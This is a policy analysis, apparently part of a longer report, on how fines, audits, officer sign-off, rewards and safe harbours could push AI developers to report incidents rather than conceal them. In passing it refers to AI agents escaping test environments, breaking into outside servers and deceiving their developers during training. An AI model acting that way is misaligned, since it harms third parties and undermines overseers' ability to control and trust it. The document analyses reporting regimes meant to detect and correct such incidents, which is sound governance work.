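Regulators in other industries have dealt with three of these problems. A regulator fined Twitter under the GDPR for reporting a data breach too late. Such a case depends mainly on when the company became aware of the breach.

Cruise, an American self-driving car company, gave an incomplete account of a crash in October 2023. An authority needs a second source, such as the affected party's records, to detect an omission like this.

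In 2023 US authorities fined several banks for failures in their swap reporting. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an AI scheme with an intermediary, because swap reports go to the private repositories described earlier. The banks remained responsible for accuracy even though the regulator was not the first to receive the reports. They also repeated their errors. While a single wrong entry may be an honest slip, the same error every month suggests that a company has not fixed its reporting system. New York and Illinois set higher fines for later violations, which suits that kind of failure.

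The cases help to distinguish the breaches, but the amounts of these fines are unconfirmed, so they are not a guide to how large an AI developer's fine should be.

### What a month's delay would cost

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover files a report 30 days late. The table gives the largest fine under each method, assuming the law covers the incident.

| Method | Calculation | Maximum fine | Share of annual turnover |
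|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, as in SB 53 | One violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| Illustrative daily fine | 30 × $100,000 | $3 million | 0.0075% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 30 × $1 million | $30 million | 0.075% |
| Each percentage point of a turnover-based maximum | 1% × $40 billion | $400 million | 1% |

The EU's maximum penalty for this company would be $400 million for each percentage point set in the AI Act, but that percentage is unconfirmed. Even at one per cent, the maximum would be 400 times California's cap. A court or regulator could impose much less than either maximum for a single late report.

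The company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. If the same late report broke the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the combined maximum for first violations would be $3 million, or about 40 minutes of revenue. The effect of fines of any size on developers' behavior also depends on the chance of detection and on competition between developers.

A fixed cap is simple and lets a developer know the maximum fine in advance, but further delay may add little to the fine. SB 53 links the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court could fine a developer more for a longer delay, but never more than $1 million per violation. As a share of turnover, the cap is also 80 times larger for a company with an annual turnover of $500 million than for one with $40 billion.

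Under a daily fine, a developer that has missed the deadline still saves money by reporting today instead of tomorrow. According to AI Law Wiki, New York fines developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its owners. The state's fines for unreported incidents have no comparable daily rate.

Daily fines can grow large enough to discourage late reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that discovers that a report is 300 days overdue would face up to $300 million in fines and might decide to keep quiet. Ending the daily fine after 30 days would reduce that temptation. The penalty for a missing report would also have to be reduced for developers that come forward after the 30 days, or they would still have a reason to keep quiet.

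A fine based on turnover affects large and small companies more evenly, but a court has to decide whose turnover counts. Google earns most of its money from advertising, while almost all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI. Using the whole group's turnover would prevent a company from reducing its fine by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue. But it could also make the fine for a minor error far too large, so turnover-based fines should apply only to deliberate falsehoods and missing reports.

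Daily fines are better suited to late reports. The rate could rise from $100,000 for developers with less than $1 billion in turnover to $1 million for those with more than $10 billion. The developer in the example would then pay at most $30 million for the month's delay, the same as under the FRONTIER Act.

### A named officer's signature

A law can require a senior officer to sign a report and certify that it is accurate. The FRONTIER Act requires this kind of sign-off for outside assessments and audits but not for developers' own incident reports. The lead partner at a verification organisation must certify that its assessment "is accurate and does not omit any material information", and the lead auditor must sign the annual compliance audit.

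The signature would ensure that someone with authority at the developer knew about the incident. If an executive had signed a report on the Medicare access in mid-August, the company could not have left the matter entirely to its security team.

The signature should not delay the initial report. At 72 hours, an officer can certify only that they asked the relevant staff and that the report includes the important facts those staff knew. The officer should certify the closing report as accurate and complete. The officer who signs should have the authority to stop a test or remove a model from use, because otherwise the company could give the task to a junior manager and blame that person later.

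Personal penalties should apply only to an officer who knew that the report was false or ignored clear signs that it was. An officer who risked a personal fine for every mistake would have lawyers check each sentence, and the affected party would wait longer for help. Certification does little about incidents that nobody has found, because an officer can honestly sign a report that leaves them out.

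### Suspending training or deployment

Suspending a model would be an excessive punishment for missing a reporting deadline by a few days. It could cost the developer far more than a $1 million fine, and it would also affect customers who had nothing to do with the late report.

A pause makes more sense when the developer is withholding facts that officials need to judge whether a danger continues. If agents have escaped from a test and the developer won't say whether it has stopped them, the authority could ask a court to pause that test until the developer provides that information. Other models could stay in use.

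Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could seek an injunction requiring the developer to comply with its reporting duty, whereas SB 53's penalty clause mentions only fines. An injunction would usually be a better first step than suspension. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on an imminent catastrophic risk, so a missing report alone would not justify using it. That power is also the only way the bill lets federal officials restrict a model because of such a risk, so they could not use a reporting dispute to avoid its hearings and time limits.

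### From suspicion to enforcement

The intermediary can refer a suspected breach without becoming the prosecutor if it sends only facts and lets the enforcing authority decide blame and penalties. The authority would already have every first-tier report, so a referral would add what the intermediary has found since then.

For the accounting firm, where the developer reported 12 files and the server log shows 15, a referral could work as follows:

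1. The intermediary sends the developer the difference and asks for an explanation within five working days. If the danger continues, it informs the authority at the same time.
2. The developer corrects the report or disputes the log.
3. The intermediary issues a finding on what the records support, without saying whether anyone acted dishonestly.
4. If the finding meets a test set by law, the intermediary refers the case. It sends the reports, the filing times, the finding and the developer's reply, but does not recommend a penalty.
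5. The authority makes its own inquiries, hears the developer and decides whether to sue.

The intermediary could be required to refer a case if a report was more than 24 hours late, or if it contained an important error that the developer did not correct or that records suggest somebody knew about before filing. A fixed test protects the intermediary's neutrality. If its staff could choose which cases to refer, developers would treat every conversation with them as a negotiation, and politicians could press staff to overlook a favoured company.

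New York's law has an early version of this process. The office that receives incident reports must consider referring them to the attorney general, who brings any case for a fine under these clauses. The office may weigh the severity of the incident, the continuing risk and the need for coordination, but it does not have to refer any particular report.

The FRONTIER Act's referral clause is narrower. It lets verification organisations refer breaches of the bill's verification rules to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, but it does not cover breaches of the incident reporting rules. An organisation that found an unreported break-in would therefore have no express right to refer it for a fine, though it could still describe the break-in in its next assessment, which goes to the Commerce Department.

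Penalties also depend on somebody being willing to act on a referral. In California, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and National Law Review notes that members of the public cannot. The FRONTIER Act would let participating state attorneys general sue too, but a federal case would block new state cases over the same violation and put existing ones on hold. A slow or lenient federal case could therefore delay state enforcement. The intermediary could make inaction visible by publishing, every six months, the number of referrals and what the authority did with them.

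The intermediary should not receive any of the fines. If its budget depended on them, developers could reasonably suspect it of looking for breaches to pay its staff. Funding it through the levy proposed earlier would avoid this.

### Honest mistakes

California and New York excuse a false or misleading statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer may sincerely report that its agent opened 12 files, but the statement is not reasonable if nobody asked the engineer who had already found that it had opened 15.

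The exception in the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words but matters less, because the bill prohibits only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, and few of those could be made in good faith. The bill doesn't prohibit a false statement that the developer made carelessly but believed. For incident reports, the state approach is better because it gives the developer a reason to check that what it reports is accurate.

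Whether a statement is reasonable should depend on the stage of the report. In an initial report, "12 files found so far, server logs not yet checked" would be reasonable even if the number later rose to 15. The developer should face no penalty if it said what it had checked and corrected the number within 72 hours of learning that it was wrong. In a closing report, after months of investigation, the same error would need a better explanation.

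Good faith should not excuse a late report. A developer can get a number wrong in good faith, but an initial report can leave that number open, so the developer has little reason to delay the whole report. If a fire or cyberattack shuts down its systems, the authority could waive the fine for the days when filing was impossible.

SB 53 does not state who must prove good faith. The developer should have to prove it, because it holds the messages and drafts that show what its staff knew when they filed. It could keep a dated copy of the evidence behind each important statement, which would take little time and let a careful company answer most accusations quickly. If the developer deletes those records after its duty to preserve them begins, a court should be free to assume they would not have helped its case.

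## Why competing developers underreport, and what changes the calculation

A developer that finds a reportable incident can report it or keep quiet and hope nobody else finds out. Besides the fine, it will consider that reporting has its own disadvantages, that the chance of discovery may be small, and that rivals may be keeping quiet about similar incidents.

### What a report costs

Reporting takes time that a developer would rather spend on its next model. Engineers have to collect logs and answer questions, and the company may have to stop a training run until it understands what went wrong. How much the delay hurts the developer depends on what its rivals are doing. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a race in which two teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. If the benefit is 4, precautions cost 1,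 and skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, two careful teams earn 1 each. If only one team is careful, it earns 0.6 and the other earns 2.4. The model concerns safety precautions in general, but a developer that halts a training run to investigate an incident would be in much the same position as the careful team.

A developer that reports an incident can also lose customers and face lawsuits. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (2014), a draft paper on American breach notification laws, lists damage to reputation and consumer lawsuits among the harms to companies that disclose, along with the expense of disclosing. A bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the one whose developer has published no incidents, even if that developer only searched its logs less carefully.

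Rivals also benefit because a notice about a failed safeguard saves them the work of discovering the problem themselves. Attackers may learn from the notice too. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes critics' concern that fast disclosure reveals weaknesses before a company can fix them, which may tempt companies to manipulate information about an incident to delay disclosing it.

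Bad news is especially expensive just before a company sells shares. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites earlier research in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. A developer that planned to raise $20 billion would receive $420 million less if it had to sell its shares at a 2.1% lower price. But investors who bought at the higher price may sue if a hidden incident comes out after the sale. An approaching sale also does not always stop a company from disclosing incidents. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October 2026, the month it filed for a planned share offering, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article.

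### When reporting pays

Let R be the total private cost of reporting, F the fine for concealment, and p the probability that somebody discovers a concealed incident. A developer that reports loses R. If it conceals the incident and somebody discovers it, the developer loses R anyway, because customers and courts learn what happened, and it also pays F. Reporting is at least as cheap as concealment when:

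p(R + F) ≥ R, which is the same as p ≥ R / (R + F)

Suppose reporting costs $50 million. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, p must reach 50/51, or about 98%. With a fine of $1.2 billion, or 3% of the $40 billion turnover in the earlier example, p needs to be only 50/1,250, or 4%. The table shows the required probability for other combinations. The $30 million column is the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act, as it would apply to a 30-day delay.

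| Private cost of reporting | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $30 million | Fine of $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 83% | 14% | 0.4% |
| $50 million | 98% | 63% | 4% |
| $420 million (the share sale above) | 99.8% | 93% | 26% |

These costs are illustrative. The true cost of reporting probably varies widely between incidents, and a developer can estimate it better than a legislator can.

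The condition also leaves out several things. A developer can lose more business if a cover-up is discovered than if it had reported the incident. If discovery would cost it $150 million in lost business instead of $50 million, the required probability under a $1 million fine falls from 98% to 33%. Reporting can also bring benefits, such as help with the investigation, which reduce R. Managers may report because they think it is right, or because they fear criminal charges. They may also conceal an incident that is likely to come out, if they expect to have sold their shares by then.

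The condition also treats all incidents alike, although p can vary enormously between them. An agent that enters someone else's server leaves traces that the developer cannot delete, but when an agent deceives its own developer during training, all the evidence may be on the developer's computers. The developer knows which kind of incident it has, so even if outsiders discover 30% of concealed incidents on average, it can keep quiet about the ones they have almost no chance of finding.

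### The advantage of not knowing

So far the developer already knows about the incident. A law that fines only knowing concealment gives it a reason to avoid finding out.

Reporting the incident costs a developer $50 million, and concealing it adds a $1.2 billion fine if outsiders discover it. If they would discover it 10% of the time, concealment costs an average of $125 million (10% of $1.25 billion), so a developer that has found the incident will report it. A developer that never searched its logs has nothing to conceal, so it pays no fine, and increasing the fine makes no difference to it. It loses $50 million only if an outsider finds the incident, an average loss of $5 million.

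Organisations learn to avoid unwelcome information. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Serious safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures.

The screening duty proposed earlier removes most of this advantage. If the fine also applies to incidents that the required screening would have found, a developer that doesn't screen faces the same average loss of $125 million as one that screens and conceals what it finds.

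A fine for unreported incidents can penalize honest companies if it also applies to incidents they never noticed. In Laube and Böhme's model, companies must report security breaches to an authority, which audits some of those that report nothing. The audits reveal every breach but cannot show whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that companies' detection systems miss 20% of breaches, and they call even that optimistic. A company that reports every breach it finds will therefore still pay some fines for those it missed, and higher fines increase its losses.

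An AI law can partly avoid this problem, because a developer's records often show whether an engineer opened an alert. A developer that screened on time should pay nothing for an incident its screening missed.

Stronger incentives to search may also draw money away from preventing incidents. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds that companies required to report breaches may spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them. An AI developer, for example, might hire more people to read logs while leaving its test environment easy to escape.

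### A game between two developers

Because developers compete for customers, publicly reporting incidents hurts a developer more when its rivals don't report theirs. Customers then see one unsafe company instead of a problem that the whole industry has.

A simple game shows the difference. Two developers have each had an incident, and each must decide what to do without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative and measure each developer's gain or loss.

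| | Rival reports | Rival conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer reports** | Each gets 1 | Developer gets −10, rival gets 6 |
| **Developer conceals** | Developer gets 6, rival gets −10 | Each gets 0 |

Without a penalty, a developer does better by concealing incidents, whatever its rival does. If the rival reports, the developer gets 6 by concealing and 1 by reporting. If the rival conceals, the developer gets 0 by concealing and −10 by reporting. Both therefore conceal and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had reported.

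A fine for concealment adds an expected penalty to the calculation, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An expected penalty of 10 could be a 10% chance of losing 100 or a 50% chance of losing 20.

| Expected penalty | Best choice if the rival reports | Best choice if the rival conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Conceal | Conceal |
| Between 5 and 10 | Report | Conceal |
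| 10 or more | Report | Report |

At exactly 10, a developer with a silent rival loses the same amount either way, so a slightly higher penalty would settle the matter.

Between 5 and 10, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. With an expected penalty of 7, both get 1 if both report, and both get −7 if both conceal. Yet a developer that expects its rival to conceal will still do the same, because reporting alone would cost it 10. It should report only if it thinks the chance that its rival will report is at least 60%. For an expected penalty E in this range, the general rule is:

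required chance that the rival reports = (10 − E) / 5

At a penalty of 9, the required chance that rivals will comply is 20%, and at a penalty of 6 it is 80%. A law can therefore succeed with a smaller penalty if it gives developers good reason to believe that their rivals will comply.

In the game, each developer prefers that both report but does not want to report alone. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, yet continue to decide for themselves what to disclose. The companies may also have wanted to sound cooperative after a bad few months.

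The game leaves out much about real developers. They compete with the same rivals year after year, so one company's openness may encourage others to follow. There are also more than two developers, and one that reports nothing may have had no incident.

#### Who must be covered

If a developer's rival is exempt from reporting, the developer has to assume that the rival will conceal incidents. In the game, it then takes an expected penalty of 10 to make the developer report, compared with 5 when it can count on its rival to report too.

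The California and New York laws exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million from the fines, so a well-funded newcomer could compete for the same customers as the largest developers without facing a penalty for failing to report incidents. Scaling the fine to revenue would keep it affordable for small companies without reducing it to zero.

A reporting duty that applied only to developers headquartered in the country would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Covering every frontier model offered in the country would avoid this. The duty would be hard to enforce against a company with no local staff or assets, but the government could stop buying that company's models and require its contractors to do the same.

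#### Publishing on the same day

The lone reporter's loss of 10 comes largely from being the only company in the news. An intermediary can reduce this loss by publishing all developers' records together. Under the timetable proposed earlier, each incident would become public 30 days after the initial report. The intermediary could instead publish on the first working day of each month, releasing every record that has passed the 30-day mark. The public would wait up to a month longer, but the affected party and other developers would already have been warned.

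Same-day publication does little to keep a developer from standing out when it is the only one to file a report that month. Each release should therefore include an entry for every developer, even if it records only that the company screened 300,000 runs and reported nothing. Readers could then see whether a clean record came from careful searching.

If these changes reduced the lone reporter's loss from 10 to 4 and its rival's gain from 6 to 3, an expected penalty of 4 would be enough to make reporting the best choice in every case.

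One developer's report can also make it riskier for others to stay silent. If a developer reports that its agents escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, the intermediary can ask every other user of that software to search its logs for escapes through the same flaw. A rival that has been hiding such an escape must then disclose it or lie when asked directly.

### Making confession cheaper than discovery

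*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an authority can save money by offering a smaller, certain penalty to people and companies that report their own violations.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 300 have broken a rule. An authority examines 20% of all companies at random, or 200, and fines each violator it finds $10 million, so each violator expects to lose $2 million on average. If the authority instead lets companies confess and pay $2 million, a violator loses nothing on average by confessing, so all 300 do. The authority then examines 20% of the remaining 700 companies, or 140. Breaking the rule still costs $2 million on average, so the deterrent is unchanged, but the authority carries out 60 fewer examinations. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount.

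This works less well for AI incidents. In the example, the authority sets the penalty for confessing and can lower it until companies come forward. For an AI developer, much of the cost of reporting comes from customers, investors and courts. Even if the authority waived every fine for the incident itself, a developer that expected to lose $50 million in business would still expect to lose it. Legal protection can reduce the cost of lawsuits, but it can't stop customers from leaving.

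Kaplow and Shavell also conclude that, when violations differ in seriousness, the authority should most often examine those who claim to have done nothing wrong, less often those who admit to something minor, and never those who admit to the most serious violation, since they have nothing worse to hide. An intermediary searching for hidden incidents should therefore concentrate first on developers that report nothing, and then on the quarterly batches of near misses, where a developer could disguise a break-in as a blocked attempt. It would still need to investigate serious reports to find out what went wrong and whether the danger continues.

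The cost of handling the reports limits the savings. If the authority would otherwise examine 10% of companies, self-reporting saves it money only when an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report and collecting the payment. A detailed investigation of an AI break-in easily exceeds that threshold. A separate file for every blocked connection probably would not, which supports having developers report near misses in batches. This calculation also leaves out what other developers can learn from reports of near misses.

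### What audits can and cannot find

In Laube and Böhme's model, a company reports only if p ≥ R / (R + F), where p is the probability of an audit, R is the cost of disclosure, and F is the fine. If p is zero, no fine is large enough, so they conclude that a reporting law without audits cannot make companies report when disclosure is costly.

That conclusion is too strong for AI, because incidents can also become known without an audit. Hugging Face found the attack on its own servers, and journalists and outside researchers uncovered other cases. But these discoveries are mostly of incidents that affect someone outside the developer.

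Audits can also be expensive. The paper considers Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the cost of disclosure equalled the fine, the authority would have to audit half of them, about 40,000, to make reporting worthwhile.

With only about five leading developers, an AI intermediary could audit all of them every year. But the model assumes an audit finds every breach, whereas an AI auditor has to find one incident among a vast number of runs. Suppose a developer has a million runs a year that contact outside systems, and the auditor reads a random 3,000 of them. The auditor has a 0.3% chance of reading the one run the developer wants to hide. If reporting costs $50 million, the fine would have to be about $16.6 billion for reporting to be cheaper, on average, than hiding the incident.

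A random sample is much better at exposing a developer that routinely hides incidents than at catching a single hidden incident. If one run in 1,000 contained a concealed incident, the same sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one, as calculated earlier. To catch a single incident, the intermediary would need to run its own screening software over all million runs and have people read the flagged ones.

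If an auditor finds one concealed incident, the intermediary should search more widely, for example by examining two years of the developer's records. A developer hiding ten other incidents would then risk much more than the fine for one.

Some evidence from banking suggests that inspections increase reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential Italian data to compare banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to report more suspicious transactions, notably when the authority followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. However, the banks were reporting on their customers, and a developer has more to lose by reporting on itself.

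### When fines produce too many reports

Very large fines can make companies report almost everything. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) studies American banks, which must tell the government about transactions that might be money laundering. The government can fine a bank for missing a suspicious transaction but not for reporting an innocent one, so a bank worried about fines reports when in doubt.

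The same thing could happen with AI alerts. Suppose a developer's monitoring raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real incidents, and its staff judge each alert correctly 80% of the time. If the developer reports only the alerts its staff believe are real, the intermediary receives 260 reports, 80 of which (31%) concern real incidents. If the developer reports all 1,000, only 10% of the reports concern real incidents. The intermediary learns of the 20 incidents that the staff misjudged, but the reports no longer help it decide which alerts to investigate.

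A large fine can push the developer to report even alerts that its staff consider harmless. Such an alert still has a 2.7% chance of being real. With a 10% chance of discovery and a fine of $1.2 billion, the expected fine for not reporting it is about $3.2 million. If a confidential report costs a few thousand dollars to file, the developer will file it.

Takáts finds this pattern in the United States. Fines rose over roughly a decade, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more and more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, although the estimated amount of money laundered stayed about the same. These figures fit the theory but do not prove it, because prosecutions may also have fallen as prosecutors turned to other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

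The paper recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage banks from sending weak reports. A fee would be a poor choice for AI incidents because it would add to the cost of reporting and charge the most to the developers that search hardest for incidents.

AI incident reporting has better ways to maintain quality than bank reporting does. In Takáts's model, a bank's short report cannot convey how suspicious the transaction looked. An AI developer could attach the relevant logs and estimate how likely the event is to be a real incident. The intermediary could later compare these estimates with its findings and ask a developer that rated everything as urgent to improve its screening.

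Overreporting is also unlikely for the most serious events, because no company wants to be publicly named for a break-in that didn't happen. That deterrent doesn't apply to near misses, which are reported in confidential batches. The largest fines should therefore be for concealing serious events, and the fines for leaving a blocked attempt out of a batch should be much smaller.

### Paying people to find incidents

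A government can raise the chance of discovery by rewarding those who find what developers have hidden, but the effect depends on how it pays them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies must use one. A regulator can spend more and become good at detecting unsafe behaviour, or spend little and detect nothing. The companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how safely to act.

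Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches gives a good regulator reason to cut its spending. A good regulator deters the companies it watches from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its higher costs. If it cuts its spending, the companies can become careless again.

Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose a thorough audit costs a regulator $1 million more than a superficial one, and the government pays $2 million for either. After that extra cost, a thorough regulator keeps $1 million, while a superficial one keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers what it missed. With these figures, thoroughness is more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of the superficial regulator's failures, so the government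 has to be able to check regulators' work.

The model concerns safe development, but the same reasoning applies to auditors who look for unreported incidents. The intermediary could test auditors by inserting staged incidents into the logs they receive, without identifying them, and withhold payment from auditors who miss too many.

Employees are different because they may learn of an incident through their normal work and need no extra money to detect it. *Money laundering and whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) discusses paying whistleblowers out of fines and recovered assets in severe, long-running cases at banks. For AI, the size of the fine would limit the reward. A 20% share of California's $1 million maximum fine would be $200,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The reward should also depend on the developer having failed to report by its deadline.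 Otherwise, an employee could gain by going to the authority before then.

### Customers, insurers and fair comparisons

Large customers can punish concealment more severely than a law with a low maximum fine. Suppose a developer stands to make $200 million in profit from a government contract, and the government can cancel it if the developer conceals a reportable incident. The penalty for concealment then rises from California's $1 million maximum fine to $201 million, and the probability of discovery at which reporting becomes more profitable than concealment falls from 98% to about 20%.

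The contract's cancellation clause should apply only to late, missing or misleading reports. If the government may cancel because an incident occurred, the developer has even more reason to hide it. The developer must also believe that the government would use the clause. A defence ministry that depends on one developer's model might not cancel over a missing report, and the developer would know this. A smaller sanction, such as withholding part of each payment, would be easier to impose.

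Insurers could similarly refuse to pay for an incident that the developer failed to report on time. But if they raised premiums sharply after every report, they would make reporting more expensive. They could avoid this by basing premiums on how well a developer screens and repairs its systems. They would factor in its incidents only once they had comparable figures from its rivals.

Nuclear energy provides some support for this approach. Kierans and colleagues describe research in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged nuclear operators on how they managed risk, not only on whether they met the legal minimum. Operators that documented good practice could reduce their exposure to lawsuits and get insurance and finance more easily. But nuclear insurers have had decades to learn what good practice looks like. AI insurers have much less experience to draw on, and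 a very large developer could choose to pay for its own losses.

Publishing incidents per million screened runs, as proposed earlier, would make comparisons fairer, so developers that search thoroughly and report what they find would be at less of a disadvantage. The intermediary should publish a plain explanation next to the figures, because if customers don't understand them, rivals' sales teams will quote the raw counts instead.

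Developers can also benefit from what others report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some themselves. Commercially sensitive details about how a developer builds its models would go only to governments. This rule encourages developers to join a voluntary scheme, but it does less to expose concealment, because a developer that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none. Urgent warnings should still go to every developer, because withholding one from a developer as punishment would endanger whoever its agents might attack next.

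### Comparing the remedies

The table starts from a reporting cost of $50 million, a fine of $30 million and a 10% chance of discovery. Concealment then costs $8 million on average, $42 million less than reporting. The third column shows how far each remedy would have to go on its own.

| Remedy | What it changes | Change needed on its own | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Chance of discovery (p) | From 10% to 62.5% | Random samples rarely catch a single incident |
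| Rewards for detection | Chance of discovery (p) | From 10% to 62.5% | Bounties stop paying auditors once deterrence works |
| Fines | Penalty for concealment (F) | From $30 million to $450 million | Encourage overreporting, and ignorance if they cover only known incidents |
| Procurement and insurance conditions | Penalty for concealment (F) | $420 million in contracts or cover at risk | The buyer may depend on the developer |
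| Like-for-like publication | Cost of reporting (R) | From $50 million to about $3.3 million | Does not stop lawsuits |

None of these changes looks realistic on its own, but a combination of smaller ones can have the same effect. If audits and rewards raised the chance of discovery to 30%, fair publication halved the cost of reporting to $25 million, and lawmakers doubled the fine to $60 million, concealment would cost an average of $25.5 million, slightly more than reporting.

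Lawmakers will have to set the first fines without knowing either the cost of reporting or the chance of discovery. Audits and broad screening are a sensible place to begin, because they would raise the chance of discovery and help to measure it. If the first two years show that developers still hide many incidents, lawmakers will have better evidence for choosing a higher fine.

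## Legal protection for those who report

A law can also encourage reporting by protecting people who report. A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes legal consequences for those who report promptly and fully. Each kind of protection has a disadvantage, usually for the people harmed by an incident or the authority enforcing the law.

### Five kinds of protection

Suppose the accounting firm in the example spends $2 million replacing its systems and warning its clients. The table shows what each protection could cost the firm and the enforcing authority.

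| Protection | Whom it protects | Cost to the affected party | Cost to the enforcing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalties | The developer, from part of a public fine | None, if it can still sue | Smaller fines |
| Immunity for the incident itself | The developer, from punishment for what its agent did | The full $2 million, if the immunity also blocks lawsuits | It cannot punish even reckless testing |
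| Bar on using the report in court | The developer and anyone the report names | It must prove its case from other evidence | It must find the same facts elsewhere |
| Confidentiality | The developer's reputation and secrets | It may never learn that it has a claim, unless the law requires a warning | Little, if it receives the report |
| Protection from retaliation | Employees who speak up | None | None; it gains a source of evidence |

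Confidentiality and a bar on use in court are different protections that are easy to confuse. Confidentiality keeps a report from the public, but in a lawsuit a judge may still order the developer to give it to the opposing firm's lawyers. A bar on use in court stops that firm from showing the report to a jury, but on its own it does not stop a newspaper from printing it.

Under a narrow bar on using incident reports as evidence, a litigant cannot quote the report but can demand the logs behind it. A wide bar also excludes evidence found because of the report, which can ruin a case. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress in 1987 on the condition that prosecutors could not use his testimony against him. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

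American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so a law can require a developer to report without offering it protection in return. An engineer who might personally face charges can still refuse to answer an intermediary's questions, and the law could compel an answer only by giving that engineer the wide form of protection.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, people and companies often give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting incidents. In a survey cited in the paper, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports, but the survey did not measure actual reporting.

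### Denmark's aviation reform

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. The controllers filed about 15 reports a year.

A law passed in 2001 made reporting compulsory and confidential. A controller who reported an incident within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined for it unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The law also made it punishable to fail to report or to breach a reporter's confidentiality.

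Naviair, the state-owned air traffic control company, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours, more than in the whole previous year. It received 980 in the first year, about 65 times as many as before.

Mistakes cannot plausibly have become 65 times as common in a year, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting more. The counts do not show which change led them to do so, because Denmark removed punishment, guaranteed confidentiality and penalised failure to report all at once, while Naviair briefed its staff and gave them feedback on what it learned. The counts also do not show whether flying became safer, because a 20% rise or fall in mistakes would not be visible in an increase that large.

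Denmark's reform, like the American aviation scheme, protected individuals, so it is better evidence about protecting engineers than about protecting AI companies. It also excluded accidents from the immunity, so it is weak evidence about protecting a developer whose AI agent has already done serious harm.

### Patient safety organisations

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer parallel to reporting through an intermediary. It covers reports that hospitals and other healthcare providers voluntarily send to patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many providers and look for common causes. The reports are confidential, and courts generally cannot use them. Medical records remain available, so an injured patient can find out which drug a nurse gave but may never see the hospital's analysis of why the nurse gave the wrong drug.

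In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organisation. Of those hospitals, 97% considered the arrangement valuable, and 80% said that its feedback had helped prevent further incidents. These are the hospitals' own opinions and do not establish that the Act reduced injuries. Without a reliable count of incidents from before the Act, a rise in reports could mean more openness, more mistakes or both. Federal health insurance rules also gave larger hospitals a reason to join besides legal protection.

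Courts have disagreed about how far the protection extends. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that the state's pharmacy regulator could not obtain reports of medication errors from the pharmacy chain Walgreens. The supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 refused to protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to make. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a document could be protected even if the hospital also used it for another purpose.

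The Kentucky and Florida decisions matter most for AI because the reports would be compulsory. If lawmakers copied the 2005 Act unchanged, courts might decide that its protection did not apply to the reports it was supposed to encourage. An AI law should therefore state which compulsory reports a court may use, and for what purpose.

### The dispute over safe harbours

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. Developers would still have other duties, with rules on preserving data and checks that they carry out repairs. IAPS proposes protecting companies from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This might cover only claims about the act of reporting, such as a claim that it broke a promise of confidentiality to a customer, or also claims about the incident itself. The difference could be worth $2 million to the accounting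 firm.

A pilot would need to distinguish an increase in reporting from an increase in incidents, and random log audits could help do this. Suppose audits before the pilot find 40 incidents, of which developers had reported 10, or 25%. If audits of the same size during the pilot find 40 incidents, of which developers had reported 24, the reporting rate has risen to 60%. If the audits instead find 80 incidents, of which developers had reported 20, reports have doubled but the rate is still 25%, and the agents are misbehaving more often.

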